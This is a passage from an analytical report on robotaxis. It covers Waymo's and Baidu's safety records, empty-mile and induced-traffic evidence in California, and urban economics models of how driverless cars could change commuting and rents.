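The most serious known failure is the Wuhan stoppage of March 2026, which Baidu had not publicly explained by early September. After a power cut stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco, the company explained how its own procedure had made things worse. The Wuhan fault seems to have been in Baidu's system, and without an explanation, a city that allows Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis cannot tell whether the same thing could happen on its streets.

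None of this shows that Apollo Go is unsafe. It has driven more than 150 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and a fleet with a very bad crash rate would probably have drawn more attention over that distance, even in China. But the case that it is safe depends on Baidu's own claims and on judgments that regulators have not made public. Waymo's results don't show whether Apollo Go is safe, because safety records differ between companies. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the institute's sample, 38 of them in 2023, its last year of driverless service.

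### Would the gain carry over to Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong?

Roads in the three Asian cities kill far fewer people for their size than American ones do, according to police figures.

| Place | Road deaths | Deaths per 100,000 residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 146 in 2024 | 1.0 |
| Hong Kong | about 90 a year | 1.2 |
| Singapore | 142 in 2024 | 2.4 |
| San Francisco | 37 in 2022 | 4.6 |
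| United States | about 39,000 a year | 11.5 |

Japan's standard count includes only people who die within 24 hours of a crash. The usual 30-day rule would raise Tokyo's figure by about a fifth, which would hardly change the ranking.

The death rate per resident depends on both how dangerous each mile is and how many miles people drive. Residents of Tokyo and Hong Kong make most of their longer trips by train, so their low death rate does not prove that a mile in a taxi there is safer than one in San Francisco. Japan has roughly 0.7 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, a little over half the American rate, which suggests that driving there is also safer per mile. If Waymo kept its American rate of injury crashes in a place where people crash half as often, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 64%.

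The safety gain also depends on who gets hurt in each city. Motorcyclists and their passengers account for more than half of Singapore's road deaths, and pedestrians are the largest group in Hong Kong. Waymo's results for pedestrians are among its best. Its motorcycle result is also good, but it has the widest range in the table, and the American cities where Waymo drives have far fewer motorcycles than Singapore. Much of Waymo's advantage comes from junctions, which are laid out differently in Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong because traffic there drives on the left. The near miss in Punggol in November involved a car turning at a crossing where pedestrians also had a green light, which is an everyday situation in all three cities.

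Rain could matter more than which side of the road cars drive on. Waymo's record comes from cities with hardly any snow, and it drove most of its miles in dry ones. Hong Kong sensibly requires Baidu's cars to stop during rainstorm warnings, so the trials there produce no evidence about the weather most likely to cause trouble.

Robotaxis save the most lives when they replace human drivers. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%. The threshold is much higher for trips that people would otherwise have made by car, because a robotaxi with 18% of the human injury rate could drive more than five miles for each mile it replaced before injuries rose. But if a passenger in Tokyo would otherwise have taken a train, every robotaxi mile adds a little risk to the streets. Professional taxi drivers, whom robotaxis would replace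 first, may also crash less or more than the average motorist.

Few lives are at stake in the first years either way. A Tokyo fleet of 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover about 5.5 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about one serious crash over that distance at the American benchmark rate, and probably fewer at Tokyo's rate. The case for starting soon in Tokyo therefore depends less on the crashes the first fleet would prevent than on what people could learn from it.

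### The data that would settle it

A city could learn within about a year whether robotaxis reduce injury crashes there too. In that time the fleet would drive 5.5 million miles and, at Waymo's American rate, have about four injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 21 over the same distance at the American benchmark, or ten if Tokyo's drivers crashed half as often. Even the difference between four and ten would be unlikely to come from chance alone. Showing a reduction in serious crashes would take much longer. Even against the American benchmark, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take two and a half years. A fleet that size would drive too few miles to show a reduction in deaths.

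This works only if each company publishes its miles. Teoh and colleagues call for federal rules that require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for supervised and driverless driving. They also want one record per crash, injuries rated on the scale that police use, and a clear distinction between remote staff who advise a car and those who drive it. That distinction matters especially in Hong Kong, where one person watches each driverless car and can take control.

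Crash counts would need to be accompanied by figures on unplanned stops in traffic, entries into closed areas, delays to emergency vehicles, and the number of cars each fault affected. Singapore's quarterly reports are a start, and Hong Kong could add to the evidence immediately by publishing the monthly figures that Baidu already sends to the city's Transport Department.

Taxi companies may have the best data on human drivers to compare with robotaxis. Waymo says that it cannot compare itself with taxi drivers because no public data cover their crashes and mileage. Nihon Kotsu runs ordinary taxis in the same Tokyo wards where it will look after Waymo's cars, so from 2027 it should have crash records and mileage for both. If it published them by district and time of day, Tokyo would have a closer comparison than any American city has had.

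## Do robotaxis add to traffic?

Robotaxis probably add to traffic, but there are still too few of them for the effect to show in traffic counts. The best evidence is the mileage Waymo reports to California. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 33.3 million miles there, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so each ride required an average of about 8.2 miles of driving, including the empty miles.

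### What one ride adds

Whether those 8.2 miles are extra depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise. The table assumes a journey of the same length in each case. *Waymo's Surge*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, puts the share of miles that Uber and Lyft drivers travel without a passenger at 36% to 45%, depending on the city, and the table uses this range for human drivers.

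| What the robotaxi ride replaces | Miles driven without the robotaxi | Miles driven with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trip in the rider's own car | 4.25 | 8.2 | +3.9 |
| An Uber or Lyft ride | 6.6 to 7.7 | 8.2 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| A lift from a relative who then drives home | 8.5 | 8.2 | −0.3 |
| A train or bus journey | 0 | 8.2 | +8.2 |
| A walk, a cycle ride or no trip | 0 | 8.2 | +8.2 |

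After dropping someone at work, a robotaxi drives on to its next passenger, while a private car stays parked. A train runs whether or not one more person boards it, so a passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi adds the full 8.2 miles of driving. Robotaxis compare best on traffic when they replace lifts from relatives, which matters mostly for teenagers and older people who no longer drive.

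The comparison with Uber and Lyft changes from quarter to quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, a Waymo ride averaged 3.93 miles and took 6.7 miles of driving. A human driver would have needed between 6.1 and 7.1 miles for a ride of that length, about the same as Waymo.

According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.71 for Waymo in California. Streetsblog NYC and Open Plans share a parent company. At those rates, a robotaxi would drive about 15% farther to carry passengers the same distance. Waymo's ratio has since risen to 0.92, which would widen the gap to about 29%.

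### Why empty miles rose

Waymo has to report its California mileage in three parts: waiting or repositioning with no ride assigned, driving to a pickup, and driving with a passenger. Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the state filings, gives monthly totals for each. The figures below are those totals divided by the number of rides. The last row applies the changes that Hubbard reports for the third quarter.

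| Period | Waiting or repositioning | To the pickup | With a passenger | Total miles per ride | Empty share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 43% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 41% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 48% |

The share of miles driven empty fell by 12 percentage points between June 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, mostly because rides got longer. Empty miles per ride fell from about 3.1 to 2.7 over the same period. If rides had stayed as short as they were in 2024, the empty share would still have been about 50%.

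Waymo's cars drove empty much more in the earliest months. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) counted about 5.1 empty miles per ride in August 2023, when Waymo started its full commercial service and carried passengers for only 36% of its driving. Passengers were on board for 53.6% of the 86 million miles driven to December 2025. The share of miles with passengers levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025, even though the number of trips kept growing. By then, a car's typical wait between rides had fallen to about 18 minutes.

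This pattern suggests that a robotaxi service gets rid of its worst inefficiency early and then improves slowly. Amazon's Zoox gave only about 13,000 driverless rides in California in June 2026, and it drove 56.7% of its miles empty that month, according to Platform Aeronaut. Waymo was in a similar position two years earlier.

The rise in the third quarter of 2026 interrupted the improvement. Miles with no ride assigned account for about five-sixths of the increase. The fleet may have been too large for weak demand in July and August, but cars preparing new territory would also add such miles. The drive to the pickup also lengthened by about a fifth. A surplus of cars alone should have shortened it, so the cars were probably also spread over a larger area or had to take slower, less direct routes.

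MBI Deep Dives had warned that Waymo could not add many cars to its existing areas without driving more empty miles. Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Streetsblog NYC in July that the company's empty driving was "decreasing over time". That was true up to June, but empty driving did not decrease in the quarter that began in July. Teicher also pointed out that Waymo owns its cars and so pays for every empty mile, while Uber's drivers bear that cost themselves.

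How much robotaxis add to traffic depends as much on parking as on demand. Waymo's California cars are parked for about 58% of their time without a passenger. The Hunter College report estimates that each one-point fall in that share would raise empty driving by 1.5%. If cars could park for only 25% of their empty time because New York's kerbs are crowded, a fleet of 2,000 would drive roughly 62,000 extra miles a day.

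*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) describes how researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley tested the same problem in a simulation of San Francisco, with 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day. When idle cars could not wait at the kerb, the fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day, or about 8.3 kilometres per trip. An opinion piece in Streetsblog NYC (2026), apparently about the same research, says that banning kerb waiting increased driving by nearly 60%. With waiting allowed, the total would then be about 350,000 kilometres. A city that removes parking to discourage robotaxis could therefore get more driving from them, unless it also charges for the distance they drive empty.

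### What riders would have done instead

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of what Waymo passengers would have done without Waymo. The closest substitute is a study of Uber and Lyft by the University of California, Davis, from 2018 and 2019. About 9,600 people in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Orange County and San Diego recorded their trips with an app, according to the local news site 48 Hills. Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024) reports that 47% of the ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, most often public transport. A further 5.8% were trips that people would not have made otherwise.

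If robotaxi riders behaved the same way, 53% of rides would each add at most 8.2 miles and the other 47% would add about 3.9, for an average of about six miles per ride. This is close to an upper limit because some carpoolers would have been in a car anyway, and robotaxis often replace Ubers, which the Davis study could not cover. If every ride replaced an Uber or Lyft, the average ride would add at most 1.5 miles.

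Receipts give a hint about where Waymo falls in that range. *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), by the data firm YipitData, compares the trips of established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 268 customers who took up Waymo in between went from an average of 22.8 ride-hailing trips in six months to 25.3. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, about as much as the 13.2% drop among the 9,493 customers who never rode in a Waymo.

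By these figures, most of the Waymo rides added to what the customers would otherwise have spent on ride-hailing. But the receipts don't show whether the customers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed home. The 268 customers were also heavy users who chose to try Waymo, perhaps because they had moved, changed jobs or given up a car and needed more rides anyway. YipitData calls the result an association.

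Uber similarly tells its investors that robotaxis have "grown the category overall" in San Francisco, and that Austin and Atlanta, where people book Waymo's cars through Uber, are among its fastest-growing American markets, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo' Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). Uber has good reason to tell shareholders that Waymo is not taking its customers. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, based on data from Gridwise, a company that makes an app for drivers. The two accounts are compatible, because Waymo could be taking some of the drivers' work while the total number of rides grows.

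Waymo says it wants to replace private cars. Its policy manager, Anthony Perez, told a New York conference that people should find a robotaxi easier and cheaper than paying for a loan, insurance and petrol. A household that sold a car could drive less overall, even counting the miles robotaxis travel empty, because the price of each trip would change. Car owners have already paid most of the cost and pay only for fuel on each trip, while robotaxi passengers pay the whole cost every time and so have a reason to skip less useful trips. But Perez offered no evidence that riders are selling their cars, as Streetsblog NYC (2026) noted. The article also cites San Francisco's congestion report, which found that total driving in the city had risen and that Waymo might be part of the reason.

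### How fares have changed

Price affects both who switches to a robotaxi and how many new trips people make. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, has checked fares in the Bay Area twice. Molla's *As the race for autonomy heats up* describes the first comparison, from spring 2025. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) describes the second, which covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives the average fares from the second comparison.

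| Service | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Change since April 2025 | Waymo's premium, spring 2025 | Waymo's premium, winter 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | $19.69 | −3.6% | | |
| Uber | $17.47 | +12% | 31% | 13% |
| Lyft | $15.47 | +7% | 41% | 27% |

The price gap between Waymo and Uber shrank by about $2.60, and more than 70% of that came from a rise in Uber's prices. The second comparison included the Christmas holidays, when Uber's prices may be higher, so part of the change could be seasonal. Tesla's service in the area charged $8.17 on average, but it still had employees in the driver's seat, and Axios thinks Tesla is probably subsidising the rides. Tesla's customers waited about 15 minutes, compared with just under six for Waymo's.

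These fares are still far above the cost of driving one's own car and well above a bus fare, which limits how much new travel robotaxis can create today. The worry about traffic is about a future in which fares fall to the level that Templeton and other advocates predict.

### Why easier travel means more travel

People travel more often or farther when trips become cheaper or the time spent on them becomes less of a burden. Economists call the extra driving induced travel. Robotaxis could bring about both changes. Fares may drop once companies have recovered what they spent on the cars, and passengers who can read or work lose less by sitting in traffic, which economists describe as a lower value of travel time.

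The best-known evidence comes from road building. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner compared interstate highways and driving in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. When an area had 10% more lane-miles of interstate, people and firms drove about 10% farther on them. Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow, which could skew this comparison, so Duranton and Turner also used old maps, including a 1947 highway plan and railway routes from 1898. These routes influenced where interstates were built but had little to do with later demand, and the estimates based on them were almost the same.

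The extra driving came mainly from residents driving more, commercial vehicles and people moving into the area. Duranton and Turner also found that adding public transport did not reduce driving, because new drivers took the road space freed by people who switched to it. Economists using other methods have found smaller responses, and the study covers highways rather than city streets. More driving also has some benefit, because people value the extra trips they make.

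If driverless cars use road space more efficiently, new traffic will probably fill much of the space they free, so any relief from congestion may not last. If empty robotaxis slow a busy street, some other drivers will avoid it, so total driving may rise by less than the robotaxis' own mileage. The delay would last, though, because people who can use their time in the car put up with longer journeys, and some may even move farther from work.

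### A chauffeur for a week

In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Mustapha Harb and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated having a self-driving car by giving 13 Bay Area households a free chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the family's own car and could run errands or fetch people with nobody from the household aboard. The researchers tracked the households before, during and after that week.

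The households' cars covered 83% more miles in the chauffeur week. People travelled more in the evening and made more long trips, and much of the driving was done with no household member in the car. In a later experiment by the same group, with 43 households in Sacramento, miles rose by 60%, and more than half of the increase came from trips with nobody from the household aboard. Trips by public transport fell by about 70%.

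Thirteen volunteer households are too few to give a reliable percentage, and people may save up errands for a week with a free chauffeur. A chauffeur can also collect a parcel or help a grandparent to the door, which a self-driving car cannot. Both experiments found an increase, but they imitate a self-driving car that a family owns. A robotaxi passenger pays for every trip, so the increase should be much smaller while a ride costs nearly $20. The results therefore give more reason to worry about the private self-driving cars that Toyota and others plan to sell than about Waymo.

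### What ride-hailing did to San Francisco

Uber and Lyft are a closer precedent because they also sell car trips one at a time. In *Do Transportation Network Companies Decrease or Increase Congestion?* (2019), Gregory Erhardt and colleagues compared traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when ride-hailing barely existed, and in 2016. They collected the positions of Uber and Lyft cars from the companies' apps and took traffic speeds from GPS records. They used a travel model to estimate how much traffic the city would have had without ride-hailing, given its growth in population and jobs and the changes to its roads. Then they checked street by street whether speeds had fallen most where ride-hailing cars were busiest.

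Drivers' weekday delay from congestion rose by 62%, compared with 22% in the modeled scenario without ride-hailing. Ride-hailing therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, a little more than the city transport authority estimated.

Uber and Lyft objected that the study left out the growth of parcel deliveries and tourism. The objection is fair, because the study used a model to estimate traffic without ride-hailing, and it can wrongly attribute to ride-hailing any traffic the model omits. But deliveries would have had to grow on the same streets and at the same hours as Uber and Lyft to explain the whole pattern. The companies had also promised that ride-hailing would let people give up their cars. In San Francisco, any such effect was too weak to offset the added driving.

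Robotaxis could repeat this history only in part. Uber and Lyft grew from almost nothing in a city where few people used taxis, but robotaxis are arriving where ride-hailing is already common. Some robotaxi trips will replace ride-hailing trips, and these will add little traffic.

### How the simulations got their good news

The early hopes for robotaxis came from computer models, and in most of them strangers shared cars. The most influential was *Urban Mobility System Upgrade*, published in 2015 by the International Transport Forum, a think tank linked to the OECD. It used real trip patterns from Lisbon to simulate replacing every car and bus trip with self-driving cars. In one version several passengers shared a car at the same time, and in the other each car carried one party after another. The researchers ran both versions with and without the city's metro.

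The study found that shared cars alongside the metro could move everyone with about a tenth of the present number of cars, but the total distance driven still rose by 6%. With no sharing and no metro, it rose by 89%. When self-driving fleets took over only half of car travel, it rose by between 30% and 90%.

A follow-up in 2016 modelled Lisbon with shared taxis, small buses for eight or 16 people, and the existing trains. The total distance driven fell by 37% at peak hours. The two studies differ mainly in how many people share each vehicle, and that difference was enough to turn an increase in traffic into a decrease.

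*Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Spieser et al., 2014), Singapore's first fleet study, estimated only how many self-driving cars the city would need if they replaced every form of personal transport, including trains. The estimate was about 300,000, roughly a third of the passenger vehicles then in use. Traffic could still increase, because every train passenger would travel by car, and a small fleet in near-constant use can put more cars on the road at once than a larger fleet that is mostly parked.

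Yu Shen and colleagues (2018) simulated a more modest change in *Integrating Shared Autonomous Vehicle in Public Transportation System*. They kept Singapore's busy bus routes and replaced only the quiet ones with shared self-driving cars that took people to the railway station. Across 52 scenarios with different fleet sizes and different willingness to share rides, they found that this could improve the service and take up less road space. The Land Transport Authority is now trying something similar in Punggol.

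A short formula shows why sharing matters so much. If *o* is the average number of passengers during a ride and *e* is the share of miles driven empty, a fleet drives

1 ÷ (*o* × (1 − *e*))

vehicle miles for each mile that a passenger travels. Abdelhalim found about 1.4 passengers per Waymo trip throughout the first 29 months of service. With 47.9% of miles empty, this gives 1.37 vehicle miles per passenger mile. A private car with 1.5 people in it needs 0.67. To match the private car, Waymo would need 2.9 passengers on the average ride, or 1.9 if it cut empty driving to 20%. The Lisbon models assumed that people would share, and in California they don't.

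A 2026 review combined 195 estimates from 26 articles on self-driving cars in American cities and found an average increase of 5.95% in vehicle miles travelled (Nordqvist 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). Futurism adds that the increase appears for both shared and private cars, because empty cars return home, look for parking or drive to their next passenger. The figure is an average of forecasts, though some headlines presented it as an increase that robotaxis had already caused. It also combines studies with different assumptions, and because each article contributed more than seven estimates on average, a few articles could strongly influence the result.

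Other models still show that sharing rides can reduce driving. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) simulated on-demand shuttles in two districts of Atlanta and found that driverless ones could reduce both total distance and empty distance, especially in larger fleets. Some models leave out congestion. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats travel times as fixed in its New York, Shenzhen and San Francisco scenarios, on the grounds that a small fleet has a negligible effect. That is reasonable for planning a small fleet's routes, but such a model cannot show how a large fleet affects traffic.

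Mario Herger, who writes about self-driving cars, complains in The Last Driver License Holder's *More Traffic?* (2026) that researchers who predict jams, double parking and empty trips "think linearly" and miss what the technology makes possible. Simulations do rely on people's past habits, and companies may yet persuade people to share rides. But the 47.9% comes from cars already on the road, not from a simulation.

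### What could offset the extra miles

Driverless cars may smooth the traffic around them. Raphael Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, put more than 20 cars on a circular track in Arizona. The human drivers soon created waves of braking without any outside cause. When one car held a steady speed under automated control, the waves died down and the whole group used less fuel. The effect should be strongest on freeways, but California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from them since 11 November 2026, little more than three months after they began to return. On city streets, traffic lights and double-parked vans determine how fast traffic moves, and a robotaxi that stops to wait for remote assistance disrupts the flow.

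Robotaxi passengers also don't have to look for parking. Donald Shoup, an American parking expert, collected studies in which an average of 30% of the cars in congested downtowns were looking for a space, but the researchers had usually chosen streets where they expected to find the problem. Adam Millard-Ball and colleagues (2020) examined GPS traces in San Francisco and found surprisingly little circling. An average Waymo ride would have to save 3.9 miles of circling to make up for its empty driving. Cities would gain more by turning parking spaces into bus lanes, cycle lanes or wider pavements, but the cars would then need somewhere else to wait, which brings back the kerb problem.

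Robotaxis could reduce driving most by taking people to railway stations. Suppose a commuter who would have driven 20 miles into San Francisco takes a robotaxi two miles to the train instead. If the robotaxi drives its usual 3.9 miles without a passenger, the trip takes 5.9 miles of driving rather than 20. But if the commuter used to take a bus to the station, the robotaxi adds those 5.9 miles. Short rides to the station are also the least efficient for the company, because the car drives nearly two empty miles for each paid mile.

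Waymo began paying for such connections on 22 September 2026. Riders who use its cars before or after public transport can get $2.85 back, about the price of a Muni ride (Dow, 2026, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*). The reward is credit for future Waymo rides, requires a Visa card and is available only in the Bay Area for now. Riders get the same amount whether they would otherwise have driven or taken a bus. The third-quarter mileage covers only nine days of the scheme, and Waymo has not published how many people used it or how they reached the station before.

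Waymo earlier claimed that 36% of its San Francisco riders had used Waymo to connect to other transport, according to a 2024 repost on chatainews, *Waymo says…*. That is the share of riders who had ever done so, not the share of rides, and it doesn't show whether they drove less.

### When would the effect be large enough to see?

Waymo's cars drove 28.9 million miles in the Bay Area in the first half of 2026, based on the difference between the totals Waymo published for December and June. This is about 160,000 miles a day, or roughly 0.1% of all driving in the region. Traffic normally varies by more than that from year to year, so nobody could detect Waymo's contribution in the regional total.

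San Francisco's transport authority estimated that Uber and Lyft cars drove about 570,000 miles in the city on a typical weekday in autumn 2016, or 6.5% of all driving there. That was enough for Erhardt and colleagues to detect an effect on traffic. Waymo would account for less than 2% of driving in the city even if it did all its Bay Area driving there, and some of that replaces Uber and Lyft trips.

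A Waymo car in California drives about 170 miles a day, so a fleet of 3,300 working only in San Francisco would drive as many miles as ride-hailing cars did there in 2016. A fleet of between 2,000 and 4,000 cars would probably be enough to have a measurable effect on citywide traffic, if at least half of their miles were new. If they mainly replaced Uber and Lyft, the city could have far more of them without a visible change. A smaller fleet might measurably affect traffic on a single busy street.

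Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong are much further from that point. Waymo's planned 100 cars in Tokyo would drive about 17,000 miles a day in a city with some 40,000 taxis. Grab plans 50 cars in Singapore, and Baidu can run three without an operator aboard in Hong Kong. Traffic could worsen more in Tokyo and Hong Kong later, because so many of their residents travel by train and each one who switches to a robotaxi adds the full distance of the trip to the roads. Singapore's quota would limit the number of cars but not how far each one drives.

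California publishes monthly totals, more than most places do, but totals cannot show whether robotaxis cause delay, because an empty car slows buses on Market Street at 5 p.m. but harms almost nobody in an outer suburb at 4 a.m. The latest second-quarter filing for Waymo's paid service has nearly ten million rows of data, according to Platform Aeronaut, but companies may black out individual trips while regulators review their confidentiality claims. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends that cities require open data before they allow the service, and consider fees once they can see its effects.

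The most useful figures would be:

- miles in each of the three phases, by hour and by small district, for human-driven ride-hailing as well as robotaxis
- how long idle cars spend parked, and where
- how many passengers each ride carries
- what a random sample of riders would have done otherwise, from a survey that the city runs and the company does not
- whether households in the service area give up cars, compared with similar households outside it.

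Cities also need traffic counts from before the service starts. Erhardt and colleagues could measure ride-hailing's effect only because San Francisco had good traffic data from 2010. The comparison is easier if a company opens one district at a time, because the city can then track speeds and bus delays over the same months in districts with and without robotaxis. Tokyo can collect baseline data in the seven test wards before Waymo starts carrying passengers in 2027, and Singapore has until 2028 to collect its own.

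## Will robotaxis change where people live?

When travel gets easier, some people choose to live farther from work, in a larger or cheaper home. Many economists expect private driverless cars to have this effect, because owners would pay little for each extra mile and could work or sleep on the way. Robotaxi passengers, however, pay a fare that rises with distance, and near today's fares a long daily commute costs far too much. If robotaxis change where people live, they are therefore more likely to draw people toward the city.

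Nobody seems to have published a study of rents or house prices around a robotaxi service, so the evidence comes from economic models and from the measured effects of highways and ride-hailing.

### Why rents fall with distance

Most of the models build on one that the economists William Alonso, Richard Muth and Edwin Mills developed separately in the 1960s. In that model, all jobs are in the centre, and each household chooses how far out to live and how much space to rent. People accept a longer commute only in return for cheaper space, so rents fall with distance from the centre. The city ends where a landowner could earn as much from farming as from housing.

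Rents settle when nobody can gain by moving, which gives an exact condition:

fall in rent per square foot for each mile × size of the home in square feet = added cost of travel for each mile

If rents fell faster than this with distance from the centre, people would move outward and bid up rents there, and if they fell more slowly, people would move inward.

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and drives to work 20 days a month at an average of 30 miles per hour. Researchers typically value travel time at half the wage (Duranton 2016, *Transitioning to Driverless Cars*), so an hour in the car costs $20. That is 67 cents a mile, or 90 cents with 23 cents added for fuel and wear. Over 40 trips a month, each mile between home and work costs $36. To make up for the longer drive, the rent on a 1,000-square-foot home must fall by $36 a month for each mile farther from work, or 3.6 cents per square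 foot. At that rate, a household that wants 2,000 square feet would save $72 a month for each mile, which is why people who want a lot of space tend to live farther out.

Suppose the worker buys a driverless car, and an hour in it costs $8 because the worker can read or sleep. Each mile then costs 50 cents, or $20 a month. At the old rents, moving a mile farther out would save $36 a month and cost $20, so people would move out until rents fell by only $20 per mile. The table shows the rent on the 1,000-square-foot home before and after this change, assuming the two rent curves cross 15 miles out.

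| Miles from work | Monthly rent, ordinary cars | Monthly rent, private driverless cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,760 |
| 10 | $1,640 | $1,560 |
| 20 | $1,280 | $1,360 |
| 30 | $920 | $1,160 |

Rents would fall by 12% in the centre and rise by 26% at 30 miles out. Builders could then profitably build homes on land that used to be too remote, so the city would spread.

Real cities have several job centres, and buildings last for decades, so a city cannot change as neatly as this. *Mathematical modeling of urban sprawl* (2026) lists both among the model's limits. The basic pattern still matches real cities well. *Testing the monocentric standard urban model in a global sample of cities* (2021) reports that population density falls by an average of 8.5% per kilometre from the centre and rents by 1.4%. That is about 2.2% per mile for rents, compared with 1.8% in the first mile in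 the example with ordinary cars.

Home prices also appear to respond when driving gets harder. The University of Wisconsin–Madison paper *Do driving restrictions affect urban housing markets?* found that after Beijing restricted driving, the premium for homes one kilometre closer to a subway station rose by 6.5 percentage points, and richer people moved closer to stations. Driverless cars would make car travel easier, so the model predicts the reverse.

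### Why the models disagree

*Self-driving cars will change cities* (Zakharenko, 2016) models a typical American city of 1.9 million workers in which every commuter owns a car. In the model, driverless cars halve the cost of travel time and park themselves outside the centre. Once they cost no more than ordinary cars, the city covers 7.1% more land and the average commute is 13.9% longer. Rents rise by 34% in the very centre because workplaces replace car parks, but fall by about 40% farther out, including where the suburbs begin.

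*Self-Driving Cars and the City* (Larson and Zhao, 2017) models a city based on the average of Charlotte, Indianapolis, Kansas City and San Antonio. The modeled city grew under some parking arrangements and shrank under others. The published version (Zhao and Larson, 2020) also reports sprawl in some cases and higher density in others.

Gelauff, Ossokina and Teulings (2017), in *Spatial effects of automated driving*, used a model of the Netherlands with about 3,000 districts, fitted to the homes, jobs and commutes of 60,000 Dutch employees. They simulated private driverless cars, "taxibots" that replace buses, trams and some metro lines with door-to-door rides, and both together. In the model, private driverless cars led people to move out of the cities, while taxibots drew people in.

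*Autonomous vehicles, urban deployment, and welfare effects* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares private and shared driverless cars in a theoretical city laid out along a line. The table lists each team's assumptions and findings.

| Model | Who owns the cars | Cut in the cost of travel time | Where cars park during the day | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zakharenko | Commuters | 50% | Mostly in a belt around the centre | Land area grows 7% |
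| Larson and Zhao | Commuters | 60% | City centre, as now | Land area grows 33% |
| Larson and Zhao | Commuters | 60% | At home; new housing replaces central car parks | City shrinks |
| Larson and Zhao | A shared electric fleet | 60% | Edge of the city | Land area grows 45% |
| Gelauff and colleagues | Commuters | 20% | Not modelled | People leave the cities |
| Gelauff and colleagues | Fleets that replace most public transport | None | Not modelled | People move to the cities |
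| Li and colleagues | Commuters | 83% | Near work | Edge moves from 25.6 to 27.1 km |
| Li and colleagues | A shared fleet | 17% | None needed in the city | Edge moves from 25.6 to 20.9 km |

How much the rent curve flattens depends heavily on the value of travel time. If the worker in the earlier example valued an hour in a driverless car at $16, as Gelauff and colleagues' 20% cut would imply, the curve would flatten by only 15%, compared with 44% at $8. Nobody has yet measured how much less people mind a daily commute in a driverless car, because hardly anyone has commuted that way.

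Parking can reverse the result. In the case where Larson and Zhao's model city shrinks, each car takes its owner to work, drives home empty to park, and returns in the evening. A commuter who lives a mile farther out then pays for four extra miles of driving a day instead of two, which makes living close to work more attractive. Larson and Zhao write that Zakharenko also predicted a smaller city, but the city in Zakharenko's model grows, because larger homes need more land and the cars still need parking.

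In Li and colleagues' model, the city shrinks if more than about 29% of driverless cars are shared, almost entirely because it needs less parking. By their figures, each private car needs a space at home and another at work, and these spaces take up about a fifth of the city. Removing them moves the city's edge inward by about 5 kilometres, more than the whole change in the table. They assume that shared cars drive all day and park outside the city at night, but Waymo's cars already wait at kerbs and return to depots in town.

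The models of shared cars also leave out fares like Waymo's. Li and colleagues charge each rider a flat $21,000 a year, regardless of distance. Gelauff and colleagues keep the money cost of each journey unchanged, so their taxibots charge about the same as a bus or tram. Larson and Zhao's fleet charges 30 cents a mile and 3 cents a minute, so their result, the largest spread in the table, applies to robotaxis that cost riders about as much as running their own car.

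Gelauff and colleagues found that even with both changes at full strength, regional populations shifted by 3% at most, toward Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and their surroundings and away from smaller, isolated cities. The average distance between home and work still grew by 26%. Taxibots alone drew people into the cities but made commutes 15% longer, because people travelled farther within the cities. The share of commuters who cycled fell from 28% to 19%.

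Severe congestion may also change the result. *Hypercongestion, autonomous vehicle, and urban spatial structure* (Dantsuji and Takayama, 2023) models a city centre so jammed that adding cars reduces the number that get through. In this model, driverless cars may make commuting more expensive and reduce the suburban population, even as the built-up area spreads outward.

### What a 30-mile commute would cost

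The models suggest that who owns the car matters less than what the passenger pays for each additional mile. The table shows the cost of a one-way, 30-mile commute for the worker in the earlier example, whose trip takes an hour.

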